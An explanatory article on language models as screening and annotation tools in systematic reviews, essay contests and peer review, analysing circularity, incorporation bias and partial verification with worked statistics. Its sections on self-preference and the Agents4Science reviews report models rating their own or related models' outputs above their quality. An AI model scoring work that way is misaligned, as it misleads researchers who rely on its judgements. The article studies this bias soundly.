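# Language models as screening and annotation tools in human-judged research, and the problem of circularity

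## Where models enter human-judged research, and what circularity means

In a human-judged research pipeline, people make the final decisions or supply the reference labels, whatever tools the researchers use earlier. Examples include systematic reviews in medicine, essay competitions, peer review, the coding of interviews and many tests of AI systems. Researchers now use language models (programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt) in the earlier steps, mostly because human reading is slow and expensive. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft uses OpenAI's GPT models to judge whether Bing's search results are relevant, a job human assessors used to do. Other researchers have proposed test collections for search engines in which a model also writes the queries.

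Language models used for screening and annotation make mistakes, and researchers have long-standing ways of handling mistakes in their tools. Research about language models can have a different problem, circularity, in which the evidence about the model under study has been selected, labelled, judged or interpreted by that model or by another that shares its errors.

### One study from start to finish

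Suppose a foundation issues an open call for essays about AI. Two thousand arrive, and the twelve judges can read about 350 with care.

Before the deadline, the organisers may ask a model to draft a rubric for the judges and a codebook (a written list of categories, with definitions) for recording what the essays argue. This is the easiest use to overlook, and it limits everything afterwards, because if the draft codebook has no category for essays that reject the question, nobody will count them. Next, a model screens the essays to decide which go on to the judges. A model may also annotate each essay with a topic or a stance, either alone or by suggesting a label that a person confirms or changes. It may write half-page summaries for a judge with thirty essays to read. It may then score the finalists, as an extra juror or to break ties.

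Errors in these uses have different consequences. If a model wrongly screens out an essay, nobody sees that essay, but a wrong topic label stays in the dataset, where someone can find it later. A bad summary does harm only if a judge relies on it.

These uses are not circular if the foundation wants to know what the public fears about AI. The model is then a measuring instrument, whether accurate or not. The same pipeline, with the same error rates, becomes circular if the foundation wants to know whether essays written with the help of model X beat those written with model Y, and X did the screening.

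### Counting a tool's errors

To measure how often the screen is wrong, the organisers need reference labels, which are human labels to compare with the model's. Suppose that, for once, the judges read all 2,000 essays.

| | Judges: worthy | Judges: not worthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passed | 160 | 180 | 340 |
| Model rejected | 40 | 1,620 | 1,660 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of worthy essays that the screen passes, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of unworthy essays that it passes, here 180 of 1,800, or 10%. Still, fewer than half of the 340 passed essays are worthy, because unworthy essays outnumber worthy ones nine to one. In a real competition the judges would read only those 340, so they would find the 180 wrong passes but not the 40 wrong rejections, a gap known as partial verification.

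Reference labels can also be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for inflammation at the root of a tooth, separates three properties that people confuse: independence (whether the reference was produced without access to the test's data), accuracy (how closely it matches the real condition), and construct validity (whether it labels what the study claims to detect). A dentist who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray supplies an independent reference, but such scans detect only about 90% of the disease found in tissue samples. Circularity is a failure of independence, so even a fairly accurate reference can be circular.

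### Error that blurs and error that creates a result

Write each measurement as *m* = *t* + *e*, where *t* is the true value and *e* the tool's error. For two groups A and B,

(mean *m* in A − mean *m* in B) = (mean *t* in A − mean *t* in B) + (mean *e* in A − mean *e* in B).

If the tool's average error is the same in both groups, the last bracket is zero in expectation. Variation in *e* then makes the estimate less precise, which a larger sample can offset. For example, if a tool marks every essay two points too high, comparisons between essays are still correct even though every score is wrong.

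For yes-or-no labels, error of this harmless kind also shrinks differences between groups. With recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, a group in which a true share *p* has some property shows a measured share of *f* + (*r* − *f*)*p*. The measured difference between two groups is therefore (*r* − *f*) times the true one, and a true difference of zero stays zero. With the table's recall of 80% and false-positive rate of 10%, true shares of 30% and 20% are measured as 31% and 24%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to seven.

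If the false-positive rate is instead 10% in group A and 20% in group B, while the true share is 20% in both, the measured shares are 24% and 32%. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the difference in error rates, and a sample of a million would only make it look more certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes the same point about repeated measurements, which can converge on a wrong value because averaging may not remove a bias they share.

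A study of how newspaper coverage of the economy changed over two decades might use a model to label articles as optimistic or pessimistic. The model may make many errors, and if it mislabels older idioms, those errors may differ between the decades and produce a false result. This is an ordinary bias that the study's design gave no special reason to expect, and researchers can look for it by checking some old and some new articles. When a model labels the outputs of rival models, however, the design itself links the labeling errors to which model produced the output.

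In an extreme case, a model marks a test using its own answers as the only key. Models X, Y and Z each answer 70 of 100 factual questions correctly, and X does the marking, so X scores 100. X and Y agree on the 50 questions that both get right and on 10 where they give the same wrong answer, so Y scores 60. Z is from the same model family as X (models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry). It agrees with X on 65 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so it scores 90. The three models are equally accurate, and the ranking measures only how closely their answers match X's. This happens even without self-preference, the further tendency of a model to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

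Dietz and colleagues measured a milder form of circularity. They took the systems that research groups had submitted to a 2024 test of retrieval for text generation and re-sorted each system's results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to label relevance. The re-sorted results were better according to human labels, which is a sound finding and a reason to use such a tool inside a search system. They then used Umbrela to score the re-sorted results as well. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems.

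*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on the automatic grading of reports, warns that a shared underlying model, or even a similar prompt, can make judgements circular by accident.

### Incorporation bias and circular analysis

Diagnostic medicine calls this problem incorporation bias, which occurs when the test being evaluated forms part of the reference diagnosis. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* explains it with an imaginary study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which finger fractures will need surgery. The reference standard is whether the patient had surgery, but the surgeons looked at the X-ray when deciding whether to operate, so it helped produce the outcome it was supposed to predict. The three validation studies it reviews had the same flaw, since a roadside sobriety test served as both the test and the standard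 for impairment. Incorporation bias is not rare. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of blood tests for infection in newborns, found that in 10 of 18 studies the comparison test was also a component of the reference standard.

Including a model's score in the reference used to evaluate it can greatly inflate its apparent accuracy. Suppose true essay quality has variance 1, and a model's score and a human judge's score each add independent error, also of variance 1. The model's score then correlates 0.71 with true quality. If the reference is the average of the two scores, it measures quality better than the human score alone, because its error variance is one half. But the model's score correlates 0.87 with this reference, which is higher than its correlation with true quality. Its correlation with an equally accurate reference made without the model would be 0.58.

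Researchers are therefore tempted to include the tool under test in the reference standard. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)* describes a trial of bowel scans that had no single trustworthy reference and had to rely on a panel of doctors. Showing the panel the scans under test would make the scans look too accurate, but withholding them might lead the panel to misdiagnose patients. Having the panel commit to a diagnosis before seeing the scans would have eased the dilemma, but the planners judged this impractical at the trial's scale.

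In neuroscience, circularity can come from reusing data rather than a test. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, describe "double dipping", which means using the same dataset to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. They scanned people who looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant, depending on the task. Using the whole dataset, they selected the voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) that responded differently between any two conditions. They split the data only after this selection, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the judging task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers.

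The researchers had chosen the voxels before splitting the data, so the choice depended partly on the test half. When they selected voxels with data independent of the test, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant. Nobody could have told from the first analysis that the task result was an artefact and the object result was real but inflated.

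The same paper reviewed 134 brain-imaging studies published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%). It did not conclude that the studies' main claims were wrong; the distorted number sometimes had no bearing on the main claim, and the distortion may often have been small. It called circularity "the error that beautifies results", which helps explain why it persists. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) estimated that a related form of circular reasoning had affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade.

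The essay competition could double dip just as easily. If the organisers keep the 340 essays that model X scored highest, and then cite X's average score for them as proof of their quality, the chance errors that got some essays selected will also inflate the average.

### How anyone came to trust a thermometer

A loop does not always ruin the evidence, since people managed to build reliable thermometers despite one. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, describes the problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) and in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. A mercury thermometer is sound only if mercury expands evenly with temperature. Testing that by plotting mercury's volume against real temperature requires a thermometer one already trusts. A good theory of heat would also do, but such a theory rests on measurements with thermometers. The choice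 of liquid matters because thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can agree at 0 and 100 degrees but differ in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, according to a table from the book in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes.

People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust the thermoscope, a tube of liquid without a numbered scale, because it mostly agreed with touch. Later, they trusted it over touch when the two conflicted. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope gives one reading. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, and use what they learn with it to correct it.

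In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault stopped trying to prove which thermometer was true and instead tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied something that should not matter. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Granados Mateo stresses in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that this showed the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals but did not prove it correct. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus. The NYU notes explain that these did little harm because they measured the temperature of only a small amount of air in thin tubes, where their errors could hardly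 change the result.

Three things made this possible. First, people had a standard independent of the instruments in their own sense of hot and cold, which is crude but whose errors do not come from glass or mercury. Second, the instruments could give conflicting readings, and Regnault looked for conditions under which they would. Third, the instruments erred for different reasons, so when an air thermometer, a metal thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers all put the freezing point of mercury near −40°C, a quirk of alcohol could not explain the agreement. Even so, Chang allows that iteration can reach a dead end, and gives alchemy as an example.

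*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that language models cannot escape circularity as thermometers did. It claims that when a model evaluates generated text, one judgement justifies another of the same kind, and neither a better model nor calibration can fix this. That is too strong, since thermometers were also checked against other thermometers. The argument holds only when models are calibrated solely against models that share their errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of whether AI answers follow from their sources, took its training labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its final judgements from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and describes the two as decoupled. But both are Claude models and may share errors, so this is like Regnault changing a thermometer's glass while keeping the mercury. The study also compared its trained scoring model with human annotations, which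 is better protection against circularity, though the comparison covered only 100 samples.

*Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands via Soft-Label Bidirectional Anchoring* (2026) discloses the same weakness more openly. The researchers selected material with one DeepSeek model and evaluated it with a larger one. They acknowledged that shared training data might bias the outcome, and they calibrated the evaluator against independent human annotations. Their software also allows an evaluator from a different model family, but they had not yet run that check.

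## Screening the research literature for human reviewers

A systematic review aims to find every study relevant to a precisely worded question, so that its authors cannot pick the results they like. They first write inclusion criteria, which in medicine usually follow the PICO scheme, naming the patients, intervention, comparison and outcomes a study must have. They then search several databases with deliberately broad terms and remove duplicates, which leaves a long list of titles and abstracts. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) repeated the searches behind 25 recent reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, and the lists ranged from 152 to 39,132 abstracts.

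Traditionally, two trained people independently check every record against the inclusion criteria and settle their disagreements. They then fetch the full text of the records that pass and apply the criteria again. Most of their reading time goes to records they quickly exclude, so teams short of time often use only one reader. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane*, put the risk that a single reader wrongly excludes a relevant study at 13%.

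### How a model enters the process

The team puts its inclusion criteria into a prompt, adds the title and abstract of one record, and asks the model for a decision or a score. A program repeats this for every record. If the model gives scores, the team also chooses a threshold. People read the records that pass, and in the version that takes the least human work, nobody reads the rest.

A lower threshold raises recall and leaves more records for people to read. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a dataset for testing models at this task, sets a goal of recall above 95% with about half of the passed records relevant. It puts recall first because missed studies are harder to recover than wrongly included ones are to discard. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) asked models for a confidence score with each decision and found that the scores had limited calibration, meaning they were a poor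 guide to how often the decisions were right. A team therefore cannot read a score of 0.2 as a 20% chance of relevance. It has to set its threshold using records that people have already labelled, preferably from the same review.

A model can act as a second reader alongside a human. Suppose the human alone misses 13 of every 100 relevant records, the model misses 5, and a record goes forward if either passes it. If their misses are unrelated, fewer than 1 in 100 relevant records is lost (0.13 × 0.05 = 0.65%). But a vague abstract is hard for any reader, so the misses probably overlap. If the model misses a quarter of the records that the human missed, about 3 in 100 are lost, which is still far fewer than 13. The rule for combining their decisions matters just as much, because a team that keeps only the records that both pass would lose about 17 in 100, even with unrelated misses. Vivekanantha,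 Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, took a more cautious approach than pairing a model with one human, and added GPT-5 to two human reviewers at the full-text stage.

Other teams have the model rank the records, then read from the top themselves and stop according to some rule, for instance after a fixed share of the list. This works only if the relevant records are all near the top. Sung and colleagues gave GPT-5 Thinking the PICO criteria of each of their 25 reviews and one example of an included study, and had it rank 144,120 abstracts in all, of which the published reviews had included 1,123. A reader who stopped after the top 15% would have found 79% of the main publications but only 65% of supplementary ones such as protocols and interim reports. Finding every main publication would have meant reading 89% of the abstracts, and finding every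 supplementary one, 96%.

Sung and colleagues also tried ASReview, a program that re-ranks the remaining records each time a person labels one. In ten reviews, readers who stopped at a limit of 500 abstracts had not yet seen 11% of the included studies. This was a harsh test because the limit was the same however long the list was, and the program might have found the rest soon afterwards, so the result is easier to excuse than GPT-5's. They concluded that people must still read every abstract if a review needs all eligible studies, though they expected this to change as models improve.

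### What the readers can and cannot see

Take a review with 5,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, and a model with recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passed | 95 | 490 | 585 |
| Model rejected | 5 | 4,410 | 4,415 |
| Total | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

The human reviewers read 585 records instead of 5,000 and never see five relevant ones. They find that 95 of the 585 are relevant, so they can calculate the model's precision, the share of passed records that are relevant, as 16%. Like the essay judges, they cannot learn its recall. If the full list had held 190 relevant records and the model had missed half of them, the reviewers would have read the same 585 records and found the same 95 relevant.

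The team can't estimate recall without reading some of the rejected records. Suppose it draws 500 of the 4,415 at random and finds nothing relevant. If 0.6% of the rejects were relevant, a sample of 500 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty (0.994 to the power 500 is 0.049). At 95% confidence, then, the rejects could hold up to about 26 missed records (0.6% of 4,415), and recall could be as low as 95 out of 121, or about 78%. An exact calculation, which accounts for the finite number of rejects, lowers the 26 to about 24. In this example, the sample would miss all five missing records 55% of the time.

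To rule out recall below 90%, a team would have to read about 1,050 rejects and find no relevant ones. To rule out recall below 95%, it would have to read about 1,730, three times as many records as the model passed. The model in the example missed five relevant records, so an audit of 1,730 rejects would find none of them only about one time in twelve. Relevant records are rare among the rejects, so even a large sample contains few or none. The person reading the sample can also miss relevant records. A lone reader who overlooks 13% of relevant studies in an ordinary list may overlook more among the rejects, where the relevant records are likely to be the obscure ones.

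### Partial verification in medicine

Studies of medical tests have long had the same problem. A cardiologist who sees an abnormal exercise test may order an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, but sends most patients with a normal test home. If researchers then evaluate the exercise test using only patients who had an angiogram, they will find that it was abnormal in nearly all the diseased ones, and the test will look more sensitive than it is, because most diseased patients with normal tests are missing from the data. The test will also look more prone to false alarms than it is, because most healthy patients with normal tests are missing.

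In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction. It uses the checked cases to estimate how common the disease is among positives and among negatives, and then applies those two shares to everyone who took the test. For a screening model, let *P* be the number of records passed and *R* the number rejected, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of relevant records among the passes and the rejects that people checked. Then

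estimated recall = *aP* / (*aP* + *bR*).

Suppose the audit of 500 rejects turns up one relevant record. Among the checked records, the model passed 95 of the 96 relevant ones, an apparent recall of 99%. But one relevant record in 500 implies about 9 among all 4,415 rejects, so the corrected estimate is 95 of 104, or about 91%. The false-positive rate changes even more, from 50% (490 of the 989 irrelevant records checked) to 10%. The correction removes the bias, but the recall estimate is still very uncertain. Because the audit found only one relevant record, about 40 missed records are still possible at 95% confidence, which would put recall at 70%.

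The correction assumes that, among records with the same decision from the model, the chance that a person checks a record does not depend on whether it is relevant. Choosing records to check at random guarantees this. The assumption fails if reviewers check the rejects that look most promising, just as it fails if a cardiologist orders angiograms for the patients with normal tests who worry her most. The checked rejects then contain a higher proportion of relevant records than the unchecked ones, and the estimated recall is too low. Checking only the rejects with the lowest scores makes the estimate too high. A team may sample more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, provided that it applies the correction separately within each band of scores. If nobody checks any rejects, there are no data from which to calculate *b*.

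### Measured recall

Evaluators can usually count a model's misses directly by comparing its decisions with a completed review, but the number of relevant records is often tiny. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small model on human decisions from one review. On 8,277 records, it had a recall of 91.18%, correctly rejected 86.38% of the irrelevant records and agreed with the human coder on 86.40% overall. These percentages imply that the coder had marked 34 records as relevant and the model caught 31 of them. With so few relevant records, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 97%. The model also gave identical answers on every run, which is convenient but doesn't show that the answers were correct, since it missed the same three records each time.

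Oami, Okada and Nakada (2025), in *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews*, had four models screen records for questions from a Japanese sepsis guideline. According to the study's *Supplementary Online Content*, Llama 3.3 70B found every relevant record for four of the five questions, but two of those questions had only four relevant records each. Finding all four is compatible with true recall as low as 47%. On the remaining question, the model missed two of eight relevant records.

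The results in the same tables depend heavily on the choice of reference standard. The main analysis counted as relevant only the studies that the human team finally included. For the question with eight such studies, a secondary analysis counted 112 records as relevant, and GPT-4o passed 51 of them (46%). Ito, Ikehara and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model-Assisted Citation Screening Feasible in a Scoping Review*, also scored models against both human decisions on abstracts and decisions on full texts. The list of finally included studies is usually the better standard for judging harm to a review, since losing a record that people would have discarded after reading the full text does no harm. But that list is shorter, so the estimate is less certain.

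otto-SR, a workflow led by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto, uses GPT-4.1 for screening, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. The preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a test on 32,357 records from five reviews, with the original reviewers' decisions after full-text screening as the reference standard. otto-SR had a recall of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level human researchers, and both correctly rejected about 98% of the ineligible records. In a conference abstract with the same title, Cao (2026) called the performance "superhuman" and said that otto-SR had outperformed the traditional workflow with two human reviewers. The preprint's revised abstract describes the performance only as high.

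Part of otto-SR's lead may come from poor screening by the humans in the comparison. They missed 18% of the eligible studies, more than the 13% that Flemyng and colleagues give for a single reader, though the gap is less surprising if the 18% covers both the abstract and the full-text stage. The developers also tested their own tool and, as UBC Wiki notes, had not released it publicly, which makes an independent check difficult. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a rival system, criticizes otto-SR's evaluation for relying on a language model as judge. That criticism has little force against the screening figures, because comparing screening decisions with those of the original reviewers requires no judge. *meta-pipe* also acknowledges that otto-SR has met a standard of validation that its own system has not.

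Sung and colleagues got much worse results with GPT-5 than otto-SR did with the older GPT-4.1, so the strength of the model cannot explain the difference. They had the model rank all the abstracts, cut the list at a fixed share, and counted protocols and interim reports as studies to find, whereas otto-SR judged the eligibility of each record separately. The reviews also differed, so neither figure safely predicts how well screening will work in a new review.

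Many evaluations also use reviews published before the model's training ended, so the model may have already read the review, including the list of accepted studies. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* avoided this problem by using four reviews published after the models' training data ended. It tried 515 prompts on open models from the Llama and Mistral families. Average recall was 84%, and the models correctly rejected only 37% of irrelevant records. The prompts with the best F1 score, a single number that combines recall and precision, had a lower recall of 72% and would have cut the screening work by a little over a third. At that recall, screening the 5,000 records above would miss 28 of the 100 relevant ones. F1 is the wrong measure for choosing prompts when a review has to be complete, because it gives recall and precision equal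 weight.

Two of the five reviews in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* were still under way when the models screened their records. Across all five, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept 90% to 100% of the eligible studies at the abstract stage. Qwen 2.5 reduced the reviewers' workload the most but kept only 77% to 89%. Studies described as "prospective" may not involve an ongoing review. Ito and colleagues called theirs a prospective simulation, but its records came from a completed review.

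### When the reference standard changes after the model disagrees

Human reviewers also miss studies, so when a model finds an eligible study they overlooked, it is at first counted as a false positive. The natural response is to recheck the disagreements, as the otto-SR team did when it reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 records. Two people reviewed every discrepancy. The tool had wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the additional studies may be newer than the original searches. With the revised set of studies and data, results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

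Medical statisticians call this kind of second look discrepant analysis, and it changes the score in a predictable way. Suppose 100 studies are truly eligible and the original authors found 80. The tool passes 76 of those 80 and 15 of the other 20, so its true recall is 91%. Measured against the original list, its recall is 76 of 80, or 95%, and the 15 eligible studies it added count as errors. If people then judge every disagreement correctly, the list grows to 95 studies. The tool found 91 of these (96%) and the original authors found 80 (84%). Both percentages are too high because nobody looks for the five studies that both missed. They are inflated by the same proportion, however, so the tool's lead is real.

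That depends on the reviewers judging the disagreements correctly. If they lean towards the tool and wrongly accept its rejection of the four studies it missed, the list shrinks to 91 and the tool's recall becomes 100%. The evaluation can become circular because the output of the tool under test determines which records the reviewers reconsider and may influence their decisions. Hiding which answer came from the tool guards against that influence. So that the review isn't limited to disagreements, the reviewers also have to examine a random sample of records that the tool and the authors both rejected.

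### What the review organisations allow

In November 2025 Cochrane issued a joint position statement with the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, the health care organisation JBI and the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews on social policy. The statement, written by Flemyng and colleagues, allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Review authors remain responsible for the result, must keep human oversight, and must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible. The statement sets no minimum recall, but review authors should justify the tool in their protocol with evidence from similar reviews, and may need to pilot it on their own records.

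Cochrane endorses the aims of RAISE, a set of recommendations on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. In March 2026 it published guidance based on RAISE that sorts uses of AI into five categories, from acceptable to not acceptable. In the category "human verification required", a person typically has to read the whole output. A team that verified a screen this way would have to read the rejected papers too, so the tool would save no work. The category "requires validation within the review" suits screening better, since it lets authors use the output once they have measured the tool's performance on their own material and found it adequate.

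Rapid reviews trade some thoroughness for speed, but Cochrane's group for them still tells review authors not to automate any step fully. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025) cite a review of earlier studies in which AI tools made wrong inclusion decisions in 0% to 29% of cases, with a median of 10%. They do encourage using a model to re-examine abstracts that a lone human reader has excluded. Used this way, the model can recover a relevant study but cannot lose one, provided the first reader does not become careless because of the second check.

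Cochrane is testing AI tools inside its own reviews. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that compares AI tools, used with or without human help, with the usual two independent human reviewers. The researchers can drop weak tools and add new ones during the study. Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 proposals and said the choice was not an endorsement. Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*, says that the field has no agreed standard for "good enough" performance, and that nobody has yet quantified how often a tool's errors change a review's findings. Recall alone cannot measure this, because one missed trial may be too small to matter or may outweigh all the others. The study will measure the effect on findings directly, across roughly 15 review updates, and Cochrane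 expects results in the latter part of 2026.

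## Screening papers and contest entries

Conferences and competitions screen for quality, which careful readers often disagree about, whereas two careful readers can usually agree on whether a study meets a systematic review's written inclusion criteria. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, note that both times one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A model that disagrees with a human judge is therefore not necessarily wrong, and its measured recall depends on which judges supply the reference labels.

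### Agents4Science

Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI held an online conference, Agents4Science, in October 2025. Its papers had AI systems as lead authors, and AI systems also wrote most of the reviews. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers chose the papers. The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed the other 253 and scored them from 1 to 6, using the NeurIPS 2025 reviewing guidelines. The 79 papers with an average of 4.0 or more went to a human expert, who did not see the models' reviews. The organisers then weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

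The organisers had tuned the prompt beforehand on anonymised papers from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, using papers whose human scores they knew. They repeatedly rewrote the instructions to raise the correlation between the models' scores and the average human score. Bianchi and colleagues say the papers came from 2022 and 2025, while *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), by a team that entered the conference, says 2024 and 2025. In their account, the organisers don't report the correlation they reached or any test on papers held back from the tuning. ICLR publishes its reviews, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

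Tuning for correlation also cannot correct a reviewer's general harshness or generosity, because an error that is the same for every paper doesn't change how the papers compare. With the same prompt at Agents4Science, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that it reported only favourable results.

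*Can AI replace human paper reviewers*, a reanalysis of the conference's open data from January 2026, argues that Gemini's high scores dominated the three models' average. High scores alone cannot do that, because they would raise every paper's average by the same amount. Gemini would dominate the average only if its scores varied more from paper to paper than the other models' scores did. High scores do increase the number of papers that pass a fixed threshold of 4.0, and so the number that the experts read.

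The models' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48. Models can agree because they recognise the same quality or because they make the same mistakes, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Suppose each score has a variance of 1 and is the sum of the paper's true quality, an error shared by all three models and an error specific to one model. A correlation of 0.48 then means that quality and shared error together make up 0.48 of the variance. The average of the three scores would correlate 0.86 with true quality if all of that were quality, but only 0.61 if half of it were shared error.

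*Research Analysis*, a longer version of the same reanalysis, found that 49% of papers had a gap of three or more points between their highest and lowest scores. Yet every model review gave a confidence of 5 out of 5, so the organisers could not use the confidence ratings to find doubtful cases. The reanalysis also needs some care because its author had ChatGPT analyse the data. It treats "GPT-5-2025-08-07" as a nonexistent model, although OpenAI released GPT-5 on that date.

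### The 174 papers below the threshold

Bianchi and colleagues report no human review of the 174 complete papers that scored below 4.0. This partial verification, which also affects literature screening, leaves the models' recall unknown. The models could have rejected many good papers even if they were decent reviewers. Suppose the models' average score and an expert's score both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5. About 37 of the 79 papers that the expert would have ranked highest would then fall below the models' cut. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that human screeners might do no better, but nobody can compare them with the models without human scores for the rejected papers.

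Because the models rejected only 174 papers, the experts could have audited the rejections with less reading than they did for the 79. If they had read a random 50 of the 174 and found none worth accepting, the organisers could have said with 95% confidence that the models had rejected at most eight acceptable papers.

The organisers could also compare the models' scores with human scores only for papers the models had scored highly. On those 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average, Claude Sonnet 4's by 1.09 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.73. GPT-5 looks like the best substitute for a human reviewer, but it was also the harshest of the three, and nobody checked whether the papers that failed the screening deserved its low scores.

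*Can AI replace human paper reviewers* reports that, on papers both had scored, the models' scores were about a point higher than the experts'. Selection alone would produce part of that gap. The models' average over all 253 papers was about 3.2, but experts read only papers that the models had given at least 4.0. As in other cases of double dipping, the upward errors that got some papers selected also inflated their scores in the comparison.

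The final list of accepted papers cannot serve as a reference standard for the models either, because the organisers used the models' reviews to compile it. This affects what researchers can learn about AI research from the conference. Bianchi and colleagues observe that accepted papers involved more human guidance than rejected ones. Authors described 23.3% of all submissions as at least 95% AI work at every stage, but only 14.9% of accepted papers (about seven papers). The difference could be due to chance, and the share of papers with mostly AI work at every stage barely changed (56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances). Even a firm difference could mean either that human guidance makes papers better or that the three models rate papers with such guidance more highly regardless of quality.

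### Testing for family preference

Models from three families selected which papers people would read, and models from the same families had produced most of the papers. GPT models appeared in 62.5% of the accepted papers, and Gemini and Claude models in 33.3% each. These figures cannot show whether the screening models favoured papers produced by their own families, because Bianchi and colleagues do not give the corresponding shares for all submissions.

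The open data may allow a direct test of whether GPT-5 favours GPT papers, if the submissions identify the models that produced them. An analyst could compare GPT-5's average score with the average from Gemini and Claude, first for papers credited only to GPT models and then for papers credited to other models. If GPT-5 scored GPT papers 1.1 points below the other two reviewers, and the remaining papers 1.5 points below, it would have favoured GPT papers by 0.4 points. This comparison cancels out GPT-5's general harshness. It also cancels out any real difference in quality between the two sets of papers, provided that difference affects all three reviewers' scores equally. A preference of 0.4 would raise a paper's average by 0.13, which matters only near the threshold.

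Neither Bianchi and colleagues nor *Can AI replace human paper reviewers* reports such a test. The test would also miss any self-preference that extends to machine-written text in general, because all three reviewers would raise their scores together. Detecting this bias would require human scores for papers above and below the threshold.

### Models that advise without deciding

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. The system examined each paper in five stages, from its story to its significance,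 and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

A bad point in such a review does limited harm, because human reviewers have read the same paper and can ignore it. But the reviews could affect selection, since senior committee members saw them when deciding which papers to promote to a second phase. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. These are self-reports from volunteers, and people may not notice what has influenced them. The conference also had no comparison group, because every paper got an AI review. If the organisers had withheld it from a random tenth of the papers, they could have measured its effect on decisions. Labelling the AI reviews was still better than having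 some reviewers use models secretly.

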